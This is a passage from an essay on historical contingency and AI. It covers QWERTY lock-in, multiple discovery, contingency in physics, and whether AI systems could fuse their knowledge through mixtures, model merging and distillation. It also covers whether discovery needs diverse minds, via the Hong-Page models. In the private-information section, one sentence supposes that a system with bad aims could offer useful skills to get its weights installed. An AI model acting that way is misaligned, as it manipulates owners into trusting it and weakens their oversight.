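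Kay's own calculations support the idea that the layout is a historical accident in another sense, because they suggest it was shaped by needs specific to the 1870s. The top row contains all seven letters needed for "typewriter", which would happen in only about one in 5,000 random arrangements. The designers therefore probably put them there, perhaps so that salesmen could type the word quickly. Kay also found that QWERTY solved the jamming of the metal bars that print the letters about as well as its designers could have managed in 1873. Keyboards have kept the layout even though they no longer have those bars.

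Other famous examples are weak too. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, lists the VHS video recorder alongside QWERTY as an inferior product that won. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that its rival, Beta, came out first and that VHS could record for longer. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), looked for lasting lock-in to a worse product in laboratory markets and found none. But laboratory participants don't have years of practice to lose, so the experiment leaves out much of what keeps typists on QWERTY.

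Lock-in to something much worse therefore looks possible but less well documented than its fame suggests. It may still be more common than the record shows, because people rarely develop a losing technology far enough to find out how good it could have been.

### When several people make the same discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

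In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if the first publication hadn't led them to stop working on the problem. This was true of even the greatest scientists. Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that he later found others had made too. In Merton's view, a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries.

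Multiple independent discoveries are good evidence that individuals are often replaceable, but weaker evidence that a different history would have produced the same discoveries. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. An earlier accident could have changed either condition. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus on population. Both were also British naturalists who had collected specimens in the tropics.

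The urn example shows why a shared background matters. Suppose an urn has reached 900 red balls and 100 white. If two people each draw a ball and put it back, both will get red 81% of the time. Their agreement is evidence that the urn was mostly red when they arrived, but not that it had to become so.

The lists also count successes without a total to compare them with. We don't know how many discoveries only one person was ever close to making, or how many nobody has made. People can agree on a result and still develop it differently. British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for about a century after Leibniz's had spread through the rest of Europe, and historians often blame this for Britain falling behind.

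Discoverers with little shared background provide a better test. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers when Japan had very little contact with European mathematics. Their results were published posthumously, in 1712 and 1713. The Maya and Indian mathematicians each developed a symbol for zero, although the Maya counted in twenties and the Indians in tens. (Programs that learned board games without human examples are a more recent test of this kind.) Such cases suggest that some mathematics would turn up in almost any history, but they are much rarer than cases like Darwin and Wallace.

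### Was successful science inevitable?

Philosophers of science have asked the same question about whole theories. Ian Hacking asked, roughly, whether any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached a given correct scientific result, or at least something that implies it. People who say yes are called inevitabilists, and those who say no are called contingentists.

The physicist Sheldon Glashow, an inevitabilist, believed that intelligent aliens anywhere would have found the same system that we use to explain protons and supernovae. By contrast, the historian Andrew Pickering argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that physicists in the 1970s could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons. He thought they might have built different equipment, asked different questions and still achieved a good fit between theory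 and experiment.

Inevitabilists reply that contingentists should produce an example of this alternative physics. The demand is reasonable but hard to meet, because thousands of people spent decades on the physics we have, and a philosopher can't build a rival of the same quality alone. As with steam cars, a theory that loses early doesn't get the work that might have made it convincing.

James Cushing found an example where the alternative does exist. In the standard, or Copenhagen, interpretation of quantum mechanics, associated with Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, a particle generally has no definite position until somebody measures it, and chance is a basic part of nature. At a conference in 1927, Louis de Broglie presented a different theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. In this theory, the results look random only because we don't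 know exactly where the particles started. De Broglie soon gave it up after other physicists criticised it. David Bohm rediscovered and completed it in 1952, and showed that it gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

In *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994), Cushing argued that events could easily have happened in another order. If physicists had fully developed de Broglie's version in the 1920s, it could have become the standard, and students today might regard Bohr's view as a strange and unnecessary alternative. Experiments couldn't have prevented this, because both theories fit the results. Physicists all knew one another's work, and once most of them had adopted one approach, few were left to explore the other, much as in the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment.

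One objection is that the two histories lead to the same testable predictions and differ only in what the equations mean. That makes Cushing's case narrower than Pickering's. But interpretations influence what people discover next. John Bell was thinking about Bohm's theory when he began the work that led to his 1964 theorem, which physicists later tested experimentally. Another objection is that Bohm's theory is harder to combine with relativity, so physicists might have dropped it later even if it had won in the 1920s. Its defenders can answer that far fewer people have worked on the problem. Nobody knows how much of the difficulty is due to this neglect.

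### Contingent routes and contingent destinations

Two people who each toss a coin 1,000 times will get different sequences, but both will get about half heads. If they instead each make 1,000 draws from a Pólya urn, where every ball drawn is returned along with another of the same color, one may end up with mostly red and the other with mostly white. The route depends on chance in both cases, but the outcome depends on chance only with the urn. Disputes about whether knowledge was inevitable often confuse a contingent route with a contingent outcome. Evidence that a discovery depended on a lucky accident shows only that the route was contingent, unless there is some reason to think that nobody would have made the discovery later.

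Conventions are the clearest case of an outcome that could have been different. Everybody in a country needs to drive on the same side of the road, but which side matters much less. Keyboard layouts are similar, within the limits of what fingers can do. Taste could also have turned out partly different, if the music experiment is a guide, because quality rules out only the extreme outcomes. Technologies are more constrained than conventions because an engine has to work, but several designs may work well enough at first, and the one people adopt then gets the improvements.

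If history were rerun, people would probably reach the same mathematical theorems and measurable facts, though perhaps by a different route. Chemists might have a different name for water and use different units, but if they analysed it carefully they would still find two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom. The concepts that organise such facts could more plausibly have turned out differently, most plausibly where rival theories fit all the evidence, as in quantum mechanics. Even there, the difference may last only until somebody finds a test that distinguishes the theories.

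Even if the answer to a clear question is fixed, the whole of knowledge isn't inevitable, because which questions scientists ask can depend on their history. Hacking took a middle position along these lines. Two civilisations could agree on everything both had studied and still know very different things, and since each answer raises new questions, they might not become more alike with time. AI systems that learned separately could differ in the same way.

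## Could AI combine everything that separate systems learn?

People who have studied different things stay different partly because they cannot copy each other's knowledge. Seki and Bernoulli would each have needed years to learn what the other had learned. If AI systems could directly transfer what they learn to one another, their separate histories would matter much less, because each system could soon have whatever the others worked out.

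### The argument for fusion

Gietelink Oldenziel expects AI systems to be able to combine everything they learn separately, which is why he thinks they will have no use for markets among themselves. In *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, he lists several more human limits that make markets and institutions necessary. People learn slowly, lose some knowledge whenever they pass it on, and have to negotiate before they can work together. A person using her brain for law also can't use it for medicine at the same time.

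He thinks none of these limits need apply to AGI. Instead of teaching contract law to another system, a system that had mastered it could send over the relevant weights, giving the other years of experience in milliseconds. Companies would also have little reason to build many different systems, because general models that learn from everything tend to beat specialised ones. He relies here on computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that betting on human ingenuity against computing power usually fails. He also makes the mathematical claim that any collection of intelligences can be combined into a single one that is almost as good at any task as the member that does it best.

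Even if all of this is right, the result would be a single model, or at least a single body of knowledge. Contracts would lose their purpose only if the model's instances also formed a single agent. Instances working for a buyer and a seller, for example, would still have to agree on a price.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, where Krier works, supports much of the technical part. It lists the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. Digital systems can read and think faster than people, hold more in working memory and move between computers. Developers can copy them exactly, including all their memories, and can pause, restore or multiply them as needed. Systems can also store their experiences and replay them to train others, and similar instances can pool the raw signals they learn from.

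Genewein and colleagues describe two forms that a society of AIs might take, without concluding that AI will be one system. In one, one or more huge collectives of nearly uniform instances would share knowledge all the time and cooperate closely, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. In the other, very different specialists and generalists would organise themselves through competition, as firms do in a market. Exact copying is compatible with both. For example, a developer could put one instance through many simulated lifetimes of a single job and then make as many copies of that specialist as the work required. However, Genewein and colleagues think specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the members are one general model with different instructions.

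### What the mathematics proves

Gietelink Oldenziel's mathematical claim comes from the theory of prediction. Suppose several programs read a text one symbol at a time, and each gives a probability for every possible next symbol. The probability a program gives to the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that appeared. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of that product, measured in nats. The loss is zero for a program that was always certain and right, and 0.69 nats per symbol for one that gave a probability of 1/2 to each symbol that appeared.

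Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, combines such programs by taking a weighted average. If ν(x) is the probability that program ν gives to text x, and w_ν is the weight of that program, the mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term, which means that ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

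−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w_ν)

The mixture therefore loses at most ln(1/w) more than any member of weight w. This is true for every text, however long it is and whoever chose it.

For example, suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on two weather forecasters, one who gives a 90% chance of rain every day and one who gives 50%. If it rains every day for ten days, the better forecaster's total log loss is 1.05 nats and the mixture's is 1.74. The difference is 0.69, just under ln 2. After each day, the mixture in effect multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. By the tenth day, the better forecaster has 99.7% of the weight, so the difference in log loss will hardly grow any further.

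With 1,000 equally weighted predictors, the bound on the extra loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, for the whole text. Over a million symbols, that averages about seven millionths of a nat per symbol. The combined predictor therefore nearly matches the best of the 1,000, and nobody has to know in advance which one that is.

However, the mixture needs the next prediction from all 1,000 members before it can make its own, so it takes 1,000 times as much computing as an average member. We could drop the members that have done badly so far, but we would lose the guarantee for them, and one of them might be the best at predicting the next chapter. The theorem doesn't show that the knowledge of 1,000 predictors would fit into one network the size of a single predictor.

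The bound also compares the mixture with the best single member over the whole text. Suppose one member is better at law by 0.1 nats per symbol and another is better at chemistry by the same amount. After 10,000 symbols of law, the mixture has nearly all its weight on the law predictor and will need about 10,000 symbols of chemistry to move it back. We can fix this by adding members that follow one predictor up to some point in the text and another after it. With 1,000 predictors and a million symbols, there are about a trillion such combinations, but the natural logarithm of a trillion is only 27.6, so the mixture loses very little accuracy when it switches between specialists. The combinations all reuse the same 1,000 predictions, but we still have to run all 1,000 predictors.

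The "universal" version of the theory includes every predictor that a computer could run. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* argues for giving each one a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The bound then becomes K ln 2, which is 69 nats for a predictor with a 100-bit description and 693 million nats for one that needs a billion bits, so it may guarantee very little about a neural network with billions of weights. No computer can run this mixture exactly. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) proves that, for some very large classes of data sources, even the best-weighted mixture falls behind the best predictor for the class by an amount that grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

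Gietelink Oldenziel's claim is about tasks, and most tasks involve more than prediction. Hutter extends the result to decisions that don't affect what happens next. If a predictor that knew the true source of the data would make 1,000 errors on average, a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted predictors, one of them the true source, would make at most about 173 more. When decisions do affect what happens next, the theoretical ideal is an uncomputable agent called AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that no other agent earns a higher average reward across all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight. But AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, so a specialist could outperform it in the specialist's own field. I think the theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than Gietelink Oldenziel's, which is that one system can predict almost as well as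 any of its parts if it has enough computing power to run them all.

### Copying weights and pooling gradients

In practice, people want a combined system that costs about as much to run as one of its parts, and developers can try to build one in several ways. The simplest is to copy the weights, but this only produces more copies of what one model has learned. If one instance has learned tax law by changing its weights and another has learned Portuguese the same way, copying the first instance's weights over the second's erases what the second learned. Copying only the weights involved in tax law is difficult because learning a subject usually changes weights throughout the network. Developers can keep the changes in a small add-on called an adapter and copy only that, but it works only with the model they made it for.

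Identical instances can also combine what they learn during training. For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the model's error. If 100 identical copies process different texts, they can average their gradients and all make the same change. Every copy then benefits from all 100 texts, and the copies stay identical. This is the closest real equivalent to the Borg-like collective. It depends on each weight having the same function in every copy, since otherwise raising weight number 5,000 by 0.001 would affect each copy differently.

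Companies pool learning in this way while they train a model, but not usually while people are using it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. They could gather the records of many instances and train the next version on them. But Genewein and colleagues warn that a model may need more than a record of what another agent saw and did to learn to make good decisions. Suppose the records show that most patients who received a drug recovered. If the original instance gave the drug only to patients who were already improving, a new model could wrongly credit the drug for their recovery.

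### Merging models

Model merging tries to combine models after they have learned different things. Most methods use task vectors. A task vector is the list of changes that fine-tuning has made to a model's weights. If θ₀ is the starting model's list of weights and θₖ is the list for specialist k, the task vector is

τₖ = θₖ − θ₀

A simple merge of K specialists adds their average change to the starting model:

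θ_merged = θ₀ + c(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)/K

where c sets how strongly to apply the change. Suppose c is 1 and a certain weight starts at 0.50. Training on maths raises it to 0.58, and training on code raises it to 0.54. The average change is 0.06, so the merged weight is 0.56. But if training on code had lowered the weight to 0.42, the two changes would cancel, and the merged weight would be back at 0.50. Researchers call this interference.

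The specialists need a common starting model because the units inside a neural network have no fixed order. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. Two networks that started from different random weights may therefore have equivalent units in different places, and averaging the networks would mix unrelated weights. Developers would have to match up the units first (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*). Specialists trained from the same model mostly don't have this problem.

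Even then, the gains are small. For each of four open models, Hitit and colleagues took twelve fine-tuned versions published by other people and merged them in groups of two to twelve, using six methods. Only the oldest and simplest method, adding up the task vectors, reliably beat both the starting model and every individual version, usually by less than 1%.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Fifteen were harmless, but seven produced a model far worse than the original model its specialists were trained from. In one of those seven, a maths specialist and a coding specialist had scored 84.4 and 81.8 on a set of school maths problems, but the merged model scored 22.0.

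Lee and colleagues also found that interference grows with training. They trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the two was still harmless. They then trained both further at five times the learning rate. Each got better in its own field, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the original. The researchers' repair method removes most of the averaged change and keeps a bad merge close to the starting model. In the maths and coding case, it brought the school maths score back to 81.4. On harder maths problems, however, the repaired model scored 30.2 and the maths specialist 53.6, so much of what the specialist had learned was still missing.

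Merging works better when training has barely changed the specialists' weights. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merged a maths specialist and a coding specialist. Their developers had trained both from the open model Olmo 3 7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and in this case barely changed the weights. The merged model kept most of what each had gained and was more accurate on average than either. However, merging can make a model's confidence less reliable even when its answers are as good as before, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

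These results cast doubt on the expectation that AI systems will develop separately for years and then merge. Merging is currently most reliable for systems that began as the same system and have changed little since.

### Distillation and written notes

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of the others, so there is no need to average their weights. Companies already use it to build large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate experts in subjects such as maths and coding, then distilled them into one model. The student model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for the next token at each point towards the expert's. Because the student trains on its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

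Distilling specialist models into one student avoids most of the computing that a mixture requires. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialist teachers into one student model. Each question went to only one teacher, so the computing that the teachers needed didn't grow with their number. Only the student has to run after training. However, somebody has to decide which teacher should handle which question. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes using a subject label on each piece of training data to do this. A mixture doesn't need labels, because its weights shift towards the members that have predicted well.

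The MNN-Pocket developers also say they didn't train one model on each subject in turn because the result might have depended on the order of the subjects, making training path-dependent. When a model trains on all the subjects at once, changes that help with one may conflict with changes that help with another. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes an image model with this weakness. Training on a mixture of tasks made it good at all of them, but it fell short of the best possible performance on some, so its developers distilled specialist models into it.

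Distillation has no guarantee like the mixture's. In tests on small models, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found that the usual method quickly brought the student close to the specialists' average score, but then the student stopped improving. With a new method that also checked whether its answers were correct, the student beat each of the four specialists at that specialist's own task and scored 14 points above their average. Fusion can therefore produce a system better than the specialists it combines, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

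Distillation also takes far more computing than copying a file, because the student has to generate answers, the teachers have to assess them, and the developers have to update the weights. A common starting model still helps. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that specialists from the same base share a vocabulary, which allows token-by-token teaching. A student can still learn from an unrelated model's written answers, but it gets less information from each one.

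Instances can also share what they learn as text, without changing any weights, much as people do. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on the model Mistral Large solved 6.4% of its tasks with no memory, 10.3% when it could learn from its own experience, and 17.0% when it also received instruction. It solved 28.9% when it read a store of text that Sonnet, another company's model, had built up. The text helped a lot even though the two models have different weights, but the agent still failed at most of the tasks, and notes can leave out whatever their writer couldn't put into words.

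### Does one general model replace the specialists?

Gietelink Oldenziel predicts that whenever a specialised system beats the leading general models at a task such as medical diagnosis, the next general model will overtake it within months. We can check this against recent tests. He also thinks that one can rank AI models roughly from worst to best, with the same few at the top in nearly every subject.

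General models do have a growing advantage in training data. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares two general language models that political scientists use. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, and the newer ModernBERT on 2 trillion. ModernBERT's training text is about 600 times as large and already includes plenty of news and analysis about armed conflict, so there is less to gain from training a special model on that subject.

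Several tests support his prediction. On the medical questions in *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialised medical model. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% on questions about scientific experiments, while four science models averaged 25.0%. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) reports that general models set the highest baseline.

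However, a specialised model may lose these comparisons either because specialising doesn't help or because its developers started from an older or smaller general model. We can separate these explanations by comparing specialised models with the models they came from. *Medmarks* (2026) did this and found that medical training improved results on most of its datasets. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models did about 17% and 20% better than the models they came from, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical training of this kind, had the highest average score. So specialising usually helps a given model, but starting with a better general model often helps more.

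The clearest counterexample is a recent result on *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of difficult problems in materials research. Extra training in the subject raised an open model with 35 billion weights from 36.7% to 55.4%, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, scored 53.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the specialist matched one of the strongest general models but did not clearly beat it. A later general model may well pass the specialist, but the same training might also improve that later model and produce a new specialist that leads.

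General models don't fall into a single ranking either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared the leading ones in August 2026, before Astra came out. Claude Fable 5 led a test of work on large code collections by 15.4 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol led a test of long professional tasks by 12.2 points over the best model from any other company. In medicine, a general model may work best alongside specialised ones. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three kinds of clinical decision and found that the combination beat either type alone.

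Gietelink Oldenziel is probably right that few specialised models stay ahead for long, but that doesn't mean specialisation is disappearing. DeepSeek trains specialists to fuse them into one model, and anyone with its weights can turn it into new specialists. Each round of fusion gives the next specialists a better starting point.

### How much can one system hold?

Krier objected to a single model because it can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Several commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* raised similar points. You can paste one instance's context into another, but eventually the second instance runs out of room. Giving instances different contexts also makes each one a specialist, even if they all have the same weights.

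Gietelink Oldenziel replied that instances could share summaries, and that most jobs need little information beyond what is general to the profession. People become competent at most jobs in six months to three years, and an AI would start with the professional knowledge. Later systems might exchange internal vectors (the lists of numbers they calculate with), which could carry far more information than words. He added that a system must always be told which job to do, but that this is different from giving it the experience the job requires. He thought one model could hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them.

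An employee who reads and hears roughly 20,000 words a day would take in ten million words, or about 13 million tokens, in two years of 250 working days each. *DeepSeek-V4* is designed for contexts of a million tokens, so a summary one-thirteenth as long would fit. For a single job, his reply is convincing. But a firm with 1,000 employees would produce up to 13 billion tokens, and one context could hold less than a ten-thousandth of that. Such a firm would have to put the knowledge into the weights or divide it among instances.

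One commenter thought the answer depended on whether important new contexts appear at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them grows, and guessed that they always would. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted this for jobs in the real economy, and pointed out that the past five years had not produced many different AIs for different contexts. Neither had measurements to support their view.

### Learning without forgetting or drifting apart

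Putting new knowledge into a model's weights can damage what the model learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) calls this catastrophic forgetting when it substantially reduces the model's earlier abilities. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, which suggests that putting everything into one enormous model could be difficult.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, a method called replay. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tested replay on a small model that learned in several stages to manage computing resources. Without replay, on one series of tasks, the model ended up no better than a program that copied the answer from the most similar training example. Replay removed nearly all the forgetting and brought the model's performance close to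 that of a model that had learned everything at once. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model with 2 billion weights. Replay also requires developers to keep the old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

When commenters raised forgetting, Gietelink Oldenziel answered that research on continual learning would presumably solve it. It may, but a solution could create another problem for his argument, because instances that learn on the job by changing their own weights gradually become different models. One commenter suggested that they might then be unable to exchange what they had learned, and that sharing a new skill would require cloning the whole instance that had it. The experiment with the Japanese and biomedical models showed this difficulty on a small scale. Further training made each model better at its own subject but made the two harder to combine.

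Developers could prevent the drift by updating all instances together from a central point. But an instance that learned something useful between updates would have to keep it in its context, or write it down, until the next one. Developers can have instances that learn quickly and separately, or instances that stay identical and learn together more slowly. One compromise is to distill the separate learners into one model from time to time, though each round requires new training. Another, suggested by Lee and colleagues, is to monitor interference during training so that specialists stay close enough to merge.

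### Private information

The last obstacle is more about ownership than computing. One commenter pointed out that an instance working inside a company may have read internal documents, secret instructions and the preferences of particular users. Other instances of the same model have no access to these. Much of this information is local in Hayek's sense, and some of it is valuable only because competitors don't have it. Two rival firms might use the same model but forbid their instances to share anything, just as they forbid their employees to. As long as there are several rival developers, they won't share their models' weights with each other either.

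A perfect method of merging wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the owners would still have to agree to use it and would need a reason to trust what they received. Another commenter compared sharing weights with sharing software. Anyone can copy a function from a published library, but making it work in another program takes a lot of work, and the code may contain something harmful. Weights are harder to inspect than code, and a system with bad aims could offer useful skills to get its weights installed. A careful buyer would want tests, guarantees and someone to hold responsible, so AI systems with different owners might still need contracts even if they could merge in milliseconds.

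## Does hard inquiry need many different minds?

Even if the owners of every AI system agreed to merge them and the merger worked, the result might be bad at science. Some people who study research communities argue that investigators who think differently can solve hard problems that defeat a more capable but more uniform group. If that is also true of machines, merging them would remove the differences in thinking that AI needs for discovery.

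### The argument from human history

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas of a Google research team, rejects the idea that AI will culminate in one giant mind. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of organising individuals, not from better brains. Writing, law and bureaucracy, for example, let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, but the system still worked.

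They expect AI to continue this sequence, with billions of people and far more AI agents forming something that grows like a city. An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work and combine the results. They also want AI systems with different values to check one another. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a company's hiring software.

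This is mainly an argument against having only one agent and one controller. The copies in their example could all run on a single set of weights, so a world with only one model could still contain most of what they describe.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that the models themselves should differ. They think AI may well surpass human intellect, but that its deepest discoveries will come from teams of different kinds of systems. They give three reasons.

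A varied group searches more widely because its members get stuck in different places. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data constrained the possible structures of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix.

A varied group is also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. A 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. A few researchers kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for the hypothesis, which turned out to be right.

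Finally, some members of a group can be cautious while others take risks. Someone who follows the evidence closely will rarely pursue an unlikely idea, since most such ideas turn out to be wrong. Around 1900, most engineers could reasonably doubt that powered flight was near while the Wright brothers worked on it.

These stories all end in success, so they are limited evidence. A fair test would also count the long shots that people wasted careers on and the problems that a single well-run programme solved faster. For a more general argument, pluralists turn to economics and mathematical models.

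### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) attacked central economic planning. Hayek observed that much useful knowledge falls outside science and concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody has all of this knowledge, it changes daily, and much of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics. He concluded that the people on the spot should make most of the decisions.

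They still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. They would do the same if somebody found a profitable new use for tin, and they don't need to know which of these happened.

Applied to AI, Hayek's argument supports having instances in many contexts, but it doesn't require different models. An instance in every port could have information about the half-empty ships there, even if all the instances had identical weights. The argument does count against a system that has to collect everything in one place before it can act.

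Hayek's earlier argument about local knowledge counts less clearly against a single controller, because a company could let its AI instances decide locally and send one another something like prices. His later work raises a stronger objection. He argues that competition discovers facts nobody would otherwise have looked for, so a planner can't collect them beforehand.

### Hong and Page's ring

The best-known formal argument for variety is in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They represent the possible solutions to a problem as points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has a short list of step lengths, which it tries in order. For each length, it checks the point that many places clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

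For example, suppose ten points on a ring have the values 20, 50, 35, 15, 10, 70, 40, 90, 30 and 60. Agent A can check the points one and two steps ahead, and agent B the points three and four steps ahead. Starting from the first point, A moves to the second, worth 50, and stops because the next two are worth less. Working alone, B would stay at the first point, because the points it can check are worth only 15 and 10. A second copy of A would also be stuck at the second point, but B can move from there to the sixth, worth 70. A can then move to the eighth, worth 90, the highest value on the ring.

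Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 points and gave each agent three different steps between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 agents. They ranked the agents by the average value each reached alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. The members of each team took turns until nobody could improve the result. Over 50 trials, the teams of the best agents averaged 92.56 and the random teams averaged 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the gap widened, and the averages were 93.52 and 96.08.

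The best agents lost because they were too similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) with teams of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. On one ring, all nine of the best agents had both 4 and 12 among their steps, and together they used only five of the twelve possible numbers. Nine random agents would use about eleven on average, so they would have many more ways to continue when one of them got stuck.

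However, the agents barely differed in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The experiment therefore compares a small loss of ability with a large gain in variety. An employer or AI developer may face a very different tradeoff.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which people often cite as proof that "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that:

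- an agent never moves to a worse solution, and stops when it can't find a better one;
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent can improve on it;
- one agent has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem concerns teams drawn at random from a fixed set of agents, where the same agent can be drawn many times. It states that, with probability one, there is a team size and a larger pool for which a random team outperforms the best agents in the pool.

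In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. There are six agents, one for each face, and agent 1 is the best. If fifty throws choose a team, the chance that it includes all six agents is about 99.9%, and a team with all six always finds the best solution. If the team is instead the best fifty agents from 10,000 throws, it will almost certainly be fifty copies of agent 1, which get stuck wherever one copy gets stuck. The random team does better, but only because it contains agent 1 as well as the other five.

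Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial and has no bearing on hiring, because nobody chooses fifty employees from six applicants. She also found a counterexample in which two solutions have equal values, so an agent can move from one to the other without improving, and the whole team may get stuck. Ruling out ties fixes this. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. But she seems right that the theorem proves little beyond its assumptions, and Grim and colleagues treat the computer experiment as the main evidence.

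The theorem fits AI better than it fits people. Thompson points out that if ten copies of one algorithm paint a house, they will paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide the work. A developer can run fifty copies of the best model, but those copies needn't behave identically, because they can have different instructions and usually generate text partly at random.

### Randomness, variety and smoother problems

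Thompson had another explanation for the experiment. Random choices often improve algorithms, so perhaps the random team won because it was random. To test this, she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team.

In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defends the original explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. For example, Hong and Page's measure compares two agents' lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that used as many different step lengths as possible. Those teams clearly beat the random ones, which is strong evidence that variety was responsible, at least on these rings.

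A bigger problem is that the rings' values are completely random, so an agent that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" agents are only the luckiest, whereas an expert should also do well on new problems.

Grim and colleagues therefore made smoother rings. They gave random values to only some of the points and drew straight lines between them, so that nearby solutions had similar values. Some agents now did well consistently across rings, usually those with a step of 1 for climbing slopes and a step of 12 for jumping over valleys. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the best agents slightly outperformed the random team. If agents could take steps of up to 24 points, random teams did better again, even with an average gap of eight. So variety helps most when a problem has little structure or when there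 are many different methods to try.

Other researchers doubt that these models can settle the question. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity outperforms ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer and derives a theorem in which ability outperforms diversity.

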